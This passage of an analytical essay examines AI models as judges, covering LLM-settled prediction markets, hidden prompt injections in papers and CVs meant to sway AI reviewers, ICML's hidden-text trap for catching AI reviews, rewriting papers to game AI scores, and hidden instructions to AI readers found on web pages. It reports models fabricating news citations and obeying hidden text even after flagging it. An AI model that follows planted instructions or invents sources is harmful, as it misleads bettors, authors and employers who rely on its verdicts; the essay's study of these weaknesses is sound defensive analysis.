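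Gensyn's case for requiring a large majority to overturn a model's answer also casts doubt on Hall's view that a predictable judge is good enough. Let ε be the chance that the model is wrong, and ε* the chance that it is wrong in a way that one particular adversary has planned to profit from. With the best choice of majority, the remaining vulnerability, a measure of how easily an adversary can force a wrong result, is

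ε*(1 − ε) / (1 − ε + ε*)

Suppose a model errs 5% of the time on a market with eleven possible outcomes. If its errors are spread evenly over the ten wrong answers, ε* is 0.5% and the vulnerability is about the same. If they all fall on one answer that an adversary can foresee, ε* is 5% and the vulnerability is 4.75%. Gensyn concedes that language models tend to make such concentrated, learnable errors. Most bets also have only two outcomes, so every error falls on the same wrong answer.

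The formula assumes that bettors cannot change the model's error rate. Gensyn proves separately that if an adversary can control the first answer, no threshold does better than a simple majority, which is the rule UMA already uses. Planted evidence that reliably fools the model would give an adversary that control.

### Paying traders for evidence

A market could invite interested parties to submit evidence instead of trying to keep them away from it. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Gensyn, Harvard and the University of Tokyo, proposes paying traders for evidence as well as for correct bets. The payment for evidence is larger while the market is still uncertain. The submitted evidence settles bets on questions that no outside event will answer, such as which of two language models is better at some task.

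The market closes once a set number of pieces of evidence has arrived. For each answer i, the mechanism calculates θᵢ, the share of the evidence that supports it. It then draws the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(θᵢ/τ). When the constant τ is small, the best-supported answer almost always wins, and when τ is large, the draw is nearly even.

If 100 pieces of evidence split 60 to 40 between two answers and τ is 0.1, the leading answer wins 88% of the time. If ten of the 100 pieces are fabricated to favour the other answer, and the remaining 90 split in the original proportion, the count becomes 54 to 46 and the leading answer's chance drops to 69%. Raising τ to 1 would limit this drop to about three percentage points, but the leading answer would then win only 55% of the time even with honest evidence.

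Hossain and colleagues prove that traders can gain very little by withholding evidence, but the proof covers only traders who choose among genuine pieces of evidence. A separate verification step is meant to catch fabrications. In that step, a language model checks each submission, and traders can put up money to dispute its decision. This model is itself an AI adjudicator that reads evidence written by interested parties. That may be manageable in the paper's main example, where each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, because a verifier can often work out whether the answer is right. A report of an explosion in a wood near Jerusalem is much harder to check remotely.

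### How accurate AI judges are on honest evidence

Chainlink Labs, part of the company that supplies Polymarket's price feeds, ran an early trial of a language model as a judge. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected the full text of relevant web pages and extracted an answer. The system matched Polymarket's result on 89.3% of 1,660 outcomes. It matched 99.7% of results on sports, but only about 85% on cryptocurrency and 84% on politics. It had particular trouble with questions that required counting or ordering events over time, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in a month.

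These scores probably overstate the system's accuracy. Kota points out that Chainlink tested only markets with more than $100,000 in trading, which tend to have plenty of news coverage. Chainlink also did not exclude events that GPT-4o's training data might have covered.

Kota's study of 1,189 Kalshi questions used only markets that closed after the models' training. The three models each scored between 81.2% and 82.4%, and a vote weighted by their confidence reached 83.4%. Answering "no" every time would have scored 59%. Voting helped little because the models often made the same mistakes. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote should have reached about 91%.

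Some of these shared mistakes came from the search results. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*, which he did. The search returned ten pages about the season's hosts, but none mentioned him, and all three models answered "no". Their reasoning was sensible given the evidence, and nothing in the results would have alerted a reader to the gap. A missing page can therefore determine the answer, just as a false one can.

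Kota also had the models read each other's reasoning and vote again, and this version scored only 76.1%. Of 3,567 individual answers, the debate turned 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. These counts give little support to Kota's explanation that confident but mistaken models talked the others out of correct answers. Most of the gap must have existed before the models saw any arguments, perhaps because of differences in the prompts or between runs. The study therefore does not establish that debate makes AI judges worse, but it also gives no reason to use it.

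The most useful result for a platform is that when all three models gave the same answer, they were right 88% of the time, but when they split, the majority was right only 58% of the time. On the 563 questions where they agreed and were also highly confident, accuracy reached 97.9%. Kota proposes settling such questions automatically and sending the rest to people. Accuracy in use would probably be a little lower, since Kota chose the confidence cut-off using the same questions.

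The rule might also catch some planted evidence, as Kota suggests. A false page that misleads only two of the three models would split them and send the question to a human. But all three models read the same file, and a page that misleads all of them would produce the confident agreement that the rule treats as safe.

Wen and colleagues chose harder cases, using 259 Polymarket disputes that had reached a final resolution. They had five models with web search settle each dispute three times and took each model's majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's resolution in 89.6% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%, and two versions of GPT-4o in 78.4% and 71.4%.

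These rates measure how often the models agreed with UMA's process, not how often they were right. If a large holder forced through a false result, a model that got the facts right would be marked wrong. The researchers told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a model that came across news of the outcome might have used it anyway. Filtering the search results by date, as Kota did, is a stronger safeguard. Still, the study suggests that a model can usually reach the voters' answer in far less than four to six days.

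A second experiment tested whether models could predict disputes from a market's rules. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This matters for Hall's advice to start with low-stakes contracts, because a platform can limit the money at stake but apparently can't tell in advance which questions will be disputed.

In 2025, UMA's *Experiment* introduced the Optimistic Truth Bot, a model that published recommended outcomes on X without submitting them to the oracle. Kota puts the bot's accuracy at about 90% in one place and 78% in another, and its cost at half a cent per question. A later version checks its answers against Polymarket's live prices. This probably catches honest mistakes, because prices usually end up favoring the correct outcome. But it also lets bettors influence the judge by moving the price, which an AI judge is supposed to prevent.

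None of these studies included planted evidence, although researchers have tested such attacks on AI fact-checkers in the laboratory. Most used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models would probably do better on the same questions. But average performance on questions that nobody was trying to corrupt is a poor guide to the risk of manipulation, because a manipulator will prefer to attack questions where the judge is weak.

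### Invented news on Polymarket's own pages

An AI system can also show traders false evidence when nobody is attacking it. Polymarket displays AI-written news timelines beside many of its markets. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University collected more than 65,000 timeline entries from 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake. CJR's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) reports that the timelines presented 353 web addresses as Associated Press stories, and that the agency confirmed these were not its own.

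One entry reported that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president in 2028, which she has never said. Another, dated six weeks later, reported that her price had fallen by 40% because her campaign had run short of money. The price movements in the timelines reflect real trades, even where the events did not happen. Perhaps the system made up a cause when it had to explain a movement for which there was no news.

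A different error came from a real website. On 23 May a timeline said that the Financial Times had reported a deal between the United States and Iran, but the newspaper had written only that the two countries were "edging closer" to one. The link led to Pravda Trump, a site in a pro-Russian influence network, which had rewritten the report to say that the deal was done. The Tow Center found more than a thousand citations of that network across Polymarket, dozens of them under the names of other news organisations. Nothing suggests that the network was trying to move a betting market, but the system still failed to tell its pages apart from the Financial Times.

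The timelines carry a warning that they play "no role in how this market resolves", so these errors did not settle any bets. But an AI judge also has to search for news and work out who reported what. Misattribution would be especially harmful there, because a rule that trusts only major outlets offers no protection if the system credits a propaganda site's claim to one of them. Bettors also had a lot of money at stake on this subject. In June, a $345 million Polymarket bet on peace with Iran was stuck in a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent", according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026).

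### Where a model already decides the payout

Neither of the two largest platforms appears to let a language model decide how its markets settle. An internal team settles Kalshi's markets, and a committee handles ambiguous cases. Polymarket relies on UMA and on automatic price feeds. In *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets*, Smith (2026) reported in October that Polymarket was testing rebuilt contracts with modular oracles, which might make it easier to use a different judge for some markets.

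Gensyn's Delphi, launched in April 2026, uses AI to settle its markets and pays out in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. In *Innovations in Prediction Markets*, written in July for the crypto trading firm FalconX, Gaspar said that few if any other platforms used AI this way. Gensyn has not registered Delphi with the CFTC.

Delphi offers both checkable models, which see only the data that a market's creator supplies, and commercial models such as Claude. The commercial models can search the web, so planted web pages threaten them most directly. They may also answer differently if someone runs them again.

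Either way, the creator has to start the settlement within 24 hours of the market's close. Otherwise, the market expires and everyone receives the value of their shares at the closing price. This is a sensible fallback for a cancelled event, but it lets a person who may hold a position decide whether the model is used to settle the market at all. The creator receives a fee of 1.5% of all trading only if the settlement succeeds, which provides some protection.

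Gensyn says that a bad settlement on Delphi can be traced to a particular prompt, model and run. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* and Gaspar's article both explain how to check a verdict, but neither mentions a vote or an appeal that could reverse one. Gensyn's research proposes a supermajority vote, but only for future oracles. On Polymarket, a trader who sees a false proposal has about two hours to challenge it. UMA's voters have their faults, but this window at least gives people time to notice that a source has changed.

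As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented anyone manipulating a bet that an AI model settled. This is only weak evidence that such bets are safe. Delphi is less than a year old, at first let only invited users create markets, and specialises in niche questions where there may be little to win. Manipulation there might also be hard to spot, because outsiders may not watch a niche market's sources as closely as they watched the Paris thermometer.

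## Papers and job applications written to sway AI assessors

Changing the war map required access to someone else's system. People who submit conference papers or CVs need no such access, because they write nearly everything the assessor will read. Human assessors know this and discount what people say in their own favour. A language model may not discount it enough, and it may also follow instructions that a human reader would never see.

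In peer review, several researchers read a submitted paper, score it and recommend whether to accept it. Large machine-learning conferences such as ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS each receive around 20,000 papers a year, and one acceptance can change a career. The official reviewers are people, so an AI adjudicates a paper only if a reviewer has a chatbot do the review, which is often against the rules.

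Estimates of how often peer reviewers use AI are hard to compare. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, cite a survey in which more than half of researchers reported using AI tools during peer review, which could mean anything from fixing grammar to letting the AI decide the verdict. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, rely on detection software, which classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use models that year, so the share may be lower elsewhere. Still, an author submitting to such a conference has a fair chance of receiving at least one review written by a model.

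### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 preprints, manuscripts posted online before formal review, contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to judge them favourably. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Tokyo and KAIST in South Korea. They hid the text by making it white or using a tiny font.

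Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, repeated the search and found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts. Ten demanded only a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three dictated an outline of the whole review, including the harmless weaknesses it should mention. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, so researchers had probably copied them from one another. Lin found none on four other preprint sites.

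Lin treats 18 as a minimum, since an author can hide text in the copy sent for review and delete it before posting the paper publicly. The search could catch only people who forgot to delete the text or didn't think they needed to. It also could not show whether the hidden text earned any of the 18 papers a better review.

One Waseda professor defended hiding instructions in papers as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI despite conference bans, according to iAfrica. A hidden line has no effect on a reviewer who reads the paper, but Lin points out that a real trap would ask for something that exposes the reviewer without helping the author, such as a review of a completely different paper. All 18 instructions helped the author. Lin calls hiding them a "questionable research practice", a category of misbehaviour less serious than fabricating data. A KAIST researcher judged their own conduct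 more harshly and withdrew a paper due to appear at ICML, according to CLOVA (2025), a Korean company's AI blog.

ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares writing a paper to sway AI reviewers to bribery. An author who offers a reviewer money is guilty even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it, and the same applies to an author who tries to exploit AI reviewing even if it is banned. The conference found a handful of such papers among those it had accepted for 2025. It reported the authors to its board but did not revoke the acceptances, because the meeting was about a week away and people had probably booked their travel.

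So the first offenders risked little, and the attempt took almost no effort. ICML raised the penalty for 2026. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that the conference may now reject every paper by any author of an offending paper, including co-authors who knew nothing about the hidden text. That is harsh on a professor whose student added a line without asking, but it gives the professor, who may have ten papers at stake, a strong reason to check the file before submission.

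### How far hidden text moves a review

Some early figures on effectiveness are misleading. Lin writes that hidden instructions succeed 98.6% of the time across models, and over 94% of the time after paraphrasing. Both numbers match results in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), which measured how often a model followed hidden instructions to put a harmless marker in its review. They show that models complied, but not that hidden instructions raise a paper's score.

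Early tests of the effect on scores gave more modest results. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the instructions from the real preprints but could not show that it worked, because the model rated the paper very highly even without the instruction. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) added hidden text to 1,441 papers, which raised their average rating by about 0.35 points, to 7.21.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested both favourable and unfavourable hidden text. Keuper gave 1,000 ICLR submissions to ten models and told them that the conference accepts fewer than 25% of papers. Without hidden text, Gemini 2.5 Pro still recommended 94% of the submissions, while human reviewers' scores were favourable 43% of the time. Favourable hidden text could raise Gemini's rate only to 100%, but unfavourable hidden text lowered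 it to zero. It also lowered four other models' rates to zero, from starting points between 54% and 99%. Hidden text therefore almost completely determined these models' recommendations, and the small gains in other tests partly reflect how lenient the models already were.

Three models in Keuper's test barely reacted to either kind of text. They also broke the required answer format more than half the time, for example by giving scores that weren't on the form. Keuper suggests that skill at following instructions may make a model vulnerable. If so, the models best suited to reviewing were also the easiest to sway, at least in 2025.

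Hidden text can also make a review less useful to an editor who ignores the score. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested three small, older models on a urology paper and three deliberately flawed versions of it. The models recommended none of these papers for acceptance without hidden text and nearly all of them with it. The share of reviews that caught every planted flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. Asking the models to be strict did not solve the problem. One model stopped recommending acceptance but asked for only minor revisions every time. Because the study used versions of a single paper, the direction of the results matters more than the exact percentages.

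Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning protects models from hidden text in a manuscript in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*. They gave 180 medical manuscripts to GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4, recorded each verdict, and then inserted hidden text arguing for the opposite one. The verdict changed in 84.4% of 720 trials. When the researchers told the models to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript, it still changed in 76.8%, and they concluded that warnings do not meaningfully help.

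That conclusion fits authors' attempts to cheat less well than it seems to. The models had accepted most manuscripts at first, so most of the hidden text argued for rejection, which no author would want. Splitting the published counts by direction gives a different picture:

| Hidden text argued for | Trials | Verdict changed, no warning | Verdict changed, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 643 | 86% | 81% |
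| Acceptance | 77 | 75% | 40% |

With a warning, Claude changed only 3 of 32 rejections to acceptances. Even the 40% may be too high, because the researchers tested hidden text meant to win acceptance only on papers that a model had just rejected. These models accepted between 82% and 98% of all papers, so they might have accepted some of the rejected ones on a second reading without any hidden text.

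Models sometimes detected the hidden text and followed it anyway. After the warning, DeepSeek pointed out the hidden text in 61% of manuscripts but changed its verdict in 99%. A human editor who read the whole review would have learned of the tampering when DeepSeek pointed it out, but a system that extracted only the verdict would have missed it.

The best evidence on newer models comes from Li, Xiong and colleagues, who tested twelve models on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. Among papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, they counted how many scored higher once they added hidden text. For the three Gemini models, including one released in May 2026, roughly three quarters scored higher. For GPT-5.4 the share was between 7% and 13%, depending on the conference, and very few papers reached 8. Results for Claude Haiku 4.5 were similar.

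These low figures may be close to what chance alone would produce, because models do not always give the same paper the same rating. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had several recent models review up to 24 unaltered papers a second time. Two GPT models repeated every rating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash switched its verdict between acceptance and rejection on five of the 24.

The effect of hidden text on the same model varies widely between tests, so these results are a poor basis for ranking models as safe or unsafe. In Keuper's test, hidden text raised GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate from 54% to 100%, so at least 46% of papers gained. In the test by Li, Xiong and colleagues, the same model raised its score for at most 20% of the lower-scoring papers. The two studies used different hidden text, reviewing prompts and ways of extracting text from the file, and any of these might explain the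 gap. Even within a single study, GPT-4o-mini raised 96% of the lower scores for papers from NeurIPS 2022 but only 26% for papers from ICLR 2025.

### How ICML marked papers to catch AI reviews

The organisers of ICML 2026 used the same weakness against reviewers. Reviewers worked under either Policy A, which banned language models entirely, or Policy B, which allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A. The organisers then hid an instruction in every submitted PDF telling any model that read it to include two specific phrases in its review.

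*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that the organisers detected 795 AI-assisted reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use models. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, whom authors must nominate in return for having their own papers reviewed. The conference rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the AI-assisted reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews were AI-assisted. Early copies of the statement wrongly link the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers; the conference corrected this on 26 March.

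The organisers guarded against false accusations mainly by choosing the phrases at random. For each paper, they drew two from a list of 170,000, so any particular pair had a chance of less than one in ten billion. An honest reviewer might use one of the phrases by accident but would almost never use both. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging at least one review in the whole conference at one in 10,000. Their method comes from Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair, and three colleagues, who found no false positives when they applied their tests to more than ten thousand reviews. A person also checked every flagged review, since an honest reviewer might have noticed the hidden text and quoted it to complain about it.

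These safeguards seem to protect well against coincidence. They do less to protect co-authors, whose paper was rejected because of how one of them had reviewed someone else's. The conference made no finding against the rejected papers.

The 1% is also a minimum. The marking was public knowledge for nearly the whole review period, and anyone who knew of it could remove the instruction or edit the phrases out. Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only "the most egregious and careless uses". Before the deadline, most of the leading models they tried followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The marking will stop working as developers train models to ignore text of this kind. A conference that wants secure AI reviewers needs that training, even though it makes illicit ones harder to catch.

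The loudest objections came a few months later, when NeurIPS adopted a similar scheme. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, wrote that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Auer sometimes converts PDFs into Word files, which made the hidden text visible. He assumed the authors had put it there and rejected the first paper, then reversed his decision when he found hidden text in a second. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without realising it. The NeurIPS committee says it tells reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the paper, but this only helps reviewers who ask.

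Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blage on reviewers and does not address the larger problems of peer review. Shah replied that the method is "viable and feasible" and that it had exposed hundreds of people breaking a rule at ICML. He also reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of colleagues who paste in AI reviews. His reply answers the complaint about trust fairly well, since authors have to trust reviewers too, but not Auer's practical problem, which is that once organisers hide text in every paper, a reviewer who finds some can no longer tell whether the author is cheating.

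ICML's low risk of false accusation may not apply to NeurIPS either. Atito saw the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed, and the telltale phrases that The Transmitter quotes are ones reviewers might write anyway. If NeurIPS used a few stock phrases instead of random pairs, a match would be much weaker evidence. Its committee declined to discuss the details because that would make the scheme less effective.

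### Raising scores with nothing hidden

An author can also raise an AI reviewer's score by having a model rewrite the paper. The rewrite contains no hidden text or instructions to the reviewer, so a filter for injections won't catch it. Conferences generally allow authors to use AI to improve their writing, so the author can disclose the rewrite.

Baumann and colleagues tested "paper laundering", in which a model rewrites a paper to raise its score from an AI reviewer. They took 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and had one of three AI reviewers assess each. They then gave each paper and its review to a second model, asked it to rewrite the paper for a higher score, and had the same reviewer assess the new version. Across 24 combinations of prompts and models, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and a rewrite cost about 25 cents.

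The changes were mostly stylistic, as the name suggests. The rewritten papers had many more words of emphasis and, oddly, many more hedges. But when the researchers read five papers whose scores had risen by at least one point, they found that the model had invented content in some of them. One gained a section of made-up accuracy figures, and another gained a new theorem. An author who submitted those versions would be committing fraud, which conferences already punish. The 0.45 therefore combines the effects of better presentation and false evidence, which the study does not separate.

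Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, controlled for this more carefully. Their system could rewrite the introduction, discussion and other framing, but not the data, figures, equations or proofs. It revised each paper, collected new AI reviews and kept the revision if they improved, for up to eight rounds. Across more than 500 recent preprints and three AI reviewers, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point (the "attack success rate"). Keeping the version with the best reviews also favours lucky reviews, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller.

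Yang and colleagues found that drawing their reviewers' attention to a paper's strengths reliably helped the paper, while trying to explain away its weaknesses often backfired. The reviewers could also treat a limitation as solved when the paper had only discussed it.

A larger experiment found weaker and less regular effects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, rewrote 120 ICLR papers in opposite directions along six dimensions of style, producing 4,200 manuscripts and more than 42,000 reviews. Low original scores tended to rise after any rewrite and high ones tended to fall, but random variation between reviews would also produce this pattern. Comparing opposite versions of the same paper removes most of that noise. Versions that played up the reported evidence scored about 0.6 points higher on average than those that played it down. The gap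 between bold and cautious claims of novelty was slightly smaller, and fancy vocabulary scored almost the same as plain vocabulary.

Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to style. Strictness, an obvious remedy, makes acceptance harder for everyone and leaves the better-presented paper with much the same advantage.

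Feedback probably explains much of the gap between 0.6 and 1.21 points. Yang and colleagues' rewriting system could query the same reviewer repeatedly, while most authors do not know which model, if any, will review their paper. Official AI review could give them that information. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish the models and prompts they use so that outsiders can check them for bias. As with Delphi's published prompts, this would also let authors test drafts on the reviewer before submitting.

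One can reasonably argue that none of this is tampering, since clear writing helps readers and human reviewers also respond to confident prose. Baumann and colleagues did not ask people to score the rewritten papers, so their experiment does not show whether AI reviewers are easier to sway than human ones. Human review is also erratic. An experiment at NeurIPS found that about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from a different set of reviewers.

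Baumann and colleagues reply that human reviewers make different errors, which partly cancel out, while AI reviewers share theirs. A trick that impresses one professor may annoy another, but a single automatic rewrite raised scores from all three of their AI reviewers. This seems right to me only as an argument against relying on models alone, and some conferences have designed their review process to avoid the problem. In 2026 the AAAI conference gave every paper an AI review alongside the human ones, but the AI review included no score for a rewriting system to raise.

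### Job applications

Hidden text in CVs works in the same way, but the evidence is much more limited. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a tool for detecting hidden prompts in documents, reports finding them in numerous CVs. Almost all were instructions to recommend hiring the candidate, or something similar. The paper also reports hidden prompts in doctoral theses and coursework. These first-hand findings establish that applicants do this, but not how commonly, because the examples don't show how many honest CVs they were found among.

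None of the experiments on hidden text described above used CVs, so their success rates are at best a rough guide to hiring. The closest test outside publishing used grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* got its harmless marker into up to 89% of the AI reviews of those proposals. This suggests the weakness is not limited to research papers, though this test also measured whether the AI followed the hidden instruction, not whether it gave a better verdict.

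The incentive to manipulate AI assessors looks stronger in hiring than in peer review. Hidden text in a paper can work only if a reviewer uses a model, but an employer who sorts applications automatically uses one on every CV. The penalty for getting caught is also smaller. ICML can reject all of an author's papers, whereas an employer can usually only reject one application, which would probably have failed anyway. Unless employers share the names of applicants they catch, the applicant can try again at the next company.

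Hidden text is fairly easy to find, however, if anyone looks. Auer found the NeurIPS instructions by converting a file, and a recruiter whose software displays a CV as plain text could find a hidden line in the same way. Lin recommends that journals compare the text stored in a file with the text visible in an image of the page, and employers could run the same check. They could also let the model read only the image. When Keuper tested this on papers, the white and tiny text never reached the model.

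Neither check would detect a CV that one chatbot had rewritten to suit another. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, GPT models did all the rewriting, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. The researchers took this as a sign that models favour text like their own. If the same holds for CVs, an applicant could gain an advantage over equally qualified rivals by using the same model as the employer.

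## Hidden instructions to AI readers on live web pages

Advertisers, like job applicants, write much of the material they are judged on. Platforms that sell advertising usually check the page an advert leads to, and an AI model may do some of the checking. In December 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a page with hidden text addressed to such a model. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. According to Unit 42's longer account from March 2026, *Fooling AI Agents*, the hidden text was meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advert.

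The seller stood to gain any sales from an approved advert and had little to lose, because a competent reviewer would have rejected a scam whether or not it found the hidden text. The page contained 24 separate attempts, and labels in its code named the methods used. Its builder probably did not know which attempt would work, and adding each one took almost no effort.

Nobody has shown that any of these hidden instructions worked. Unit 42 titled its article "The First Real-World AI Ad Review Bypass", but said further down that it knew of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in use. It named no platform that had reviewed the page, so an AI reviewer may never have read it. Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, sells products that detect this kind of text, and the article lists four of them. That commercial interest is more reason to doubt the title than to doubt that the page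 contained the instructions, since the article gives the page's address and shows parts of its code.

Unit 42 grades such cases by the action requested in the text, because it can rarely see whether an attempt succeeded. A hidden comment with instructions for AI agents to delete their database therefore counts as "critical", although a model that only reads and answers has no database to delete. Attempts to get past AI moderation made up 9.5% of the purposes Unit 42 recorded, but it did not give the total. If it counted attempts instead of pages, the glasses advert alone could account for much of that share. Its other examples include a job candidate's personal website and a spa that wanted only favourable reviews.

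### Counting the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues measured how common hidden instructions to AI readers are by searching about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This gave them 1.2 billion addresses, to which they added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages in total.

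The researchers started with phrases that earlier research and incident reports had linked to prompt injection, then added synonym variants to reach 3,963 phrases. A program searched for these phrases and found 31,206 matches. Many were harmless, since tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers grouped matches that shared the same wording and setting, inspected a random sample of 1,000 groups, and gave similar groups the same label. Two reviewers then checked whether each remaining text functioned as an instruction to a machine or only described one. Fewer than half of the matches in the Common Crawl material were kept.

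The researchers did not apply this inspection to matches in HTTP headers, the technical lines that servers send with every page and browsers do not display. They accepted every header match because such phrases have no ordinary use there. Headers account for about half of the confirmed instances.

Only the Common Crawl results are much use for estimating how common the practice is, because the Censys and Shodan results came from searching for the phrases. Common Crawl yielded 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages came from 285 of nearly 25 million websites. An AI judge that read ten random pages for each question would encounter one of these pages about once in 12,400 questions. But this average rate is a poor guide to any particular dispute, because a search does not return random pages and someone with money on a question has a reason to put text where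 the judge will look.

The instructions were also repetitive. The researchers sorted them into 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95% of instances. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, is a request to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of instances were attempts to replace the model's task outright rather than to persuade it subtly. Their method contributed to that result, because many of their search phrases are ways of telling a model to drop its earlier instructions.

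Most of the text was unrelated to winning a favourable verdict. The table lists its apparent purposes across all three sources, and some instances count under more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
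| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 | 10 |

Website owners who ask for random numbers are usually annoyed that AI companies copy their sites, or are joking. The 1,521 reputation cases come closest to evidence poisoning. They include 502 demands for a positive review, found on 85 websites, and 48 attempts to promote a job candidate, found on 23. The total overstates how many people are involved, because one website supplied 541 of the cases by repeating the same text across its pages. That text declares the page the authority on its subject and tells the model to trust no other source. An AI judge that obeyed it would lose its main protection against a false source, which is comparing it with others.

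Site operators wrote about 81% of the instances in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that a site publishes for others, such as job adverts, and 2% (220 instances) were in comments and other user posts. The user posts matter for bets that are settled using a single website, because the people who write a contract may have good reason to trust the site's operator but not everyone who can post there.

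The instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular websites and much more common outside the top 100,000, though job-listing and shopping sites had raised rates even near the top. An AI judge of niche questions would probably rely more on obscure sites and so encounter more of this text than one that mostly reads major newspapers.

### How often models obeyed

The same researchers tested whether the text had any effect. They randomly selected 100 differently worded instructions, each with a page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, the HTML code, the server's full response including headers, and a structured outline of the page as a browser renders it. The researchers read the answers from all 5,200 trials.

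The models obeyed in 81 trials, or 1.6%. They obeyed most often when the page was in plain text, in 3.9% of trials, compared with 1.1% for HTML, 1.1% for the outline and 0.2% for the full response. On plain text, the smallest models reached 8%, while the other groups averaged between 2.4% and 3.4%. Khodayari and colleagues explain that converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article. HTML keeps those signs.

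Failed trials explain only a little of the low rates for HTML and full responses. These inputs are long and overflowed the limits of some models, which caused errors in 20% of HTML trials and 26% of full-response trials. Excluding the failed trials raises the rate from 1.1% to about 1.4% for HTML and from 0.2% to about 0.3% for full responses.

The closed-source models flagged the injected text in a quarter of their trials, and the smallest models did so in about 5%. In six trials, a model warned about the instruction but followed it anyway, much as DeepSeek did with hidden text in medical manuscripts.

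These rates are far below those from the manuscript experiments, where hidden text often reversed a model's verdict. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. A demand for random numbers is easy to recognize as out of place when the task is to summarize a page, but an instruction to recommend acceptance fits a task that already calls for a recommendation. Summarizing also doesn't require the model to settle a contested claim. In addition, the web sample presumably contained many pranks and protests, while the manuscript tests used text written to change a decision. The 1.6% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often the text found on the web in 2025 disturbs a summary, but weak evidence of how often well-aimed text would change a model's verdict.

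Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes a test closer to judging. Zscaler, which also sells security products, had found a fake copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text instructed models to treat the site as the real one and rank it first. Zscaler asked 26 models which web addresses they would trust for DeBank. When the real site was among the pages supplied, none chose the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page.

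Only two of the 26 models failed, and Zscaler reports one outcome per model in each setting, so chance may have played a part. Zscaler also reports no trial of the same page without the hidden text. The fake site's ordinary description already claimed to be DeBank, so the two models may have believed that claim without following any instruction. Either way, having the genuine page to compare prevented the mistake. Disputes over obscure facts often lack such a page. Even when one exists, as with Glen Powell's appearance on *Saturday Night Live*, a search may not find it.

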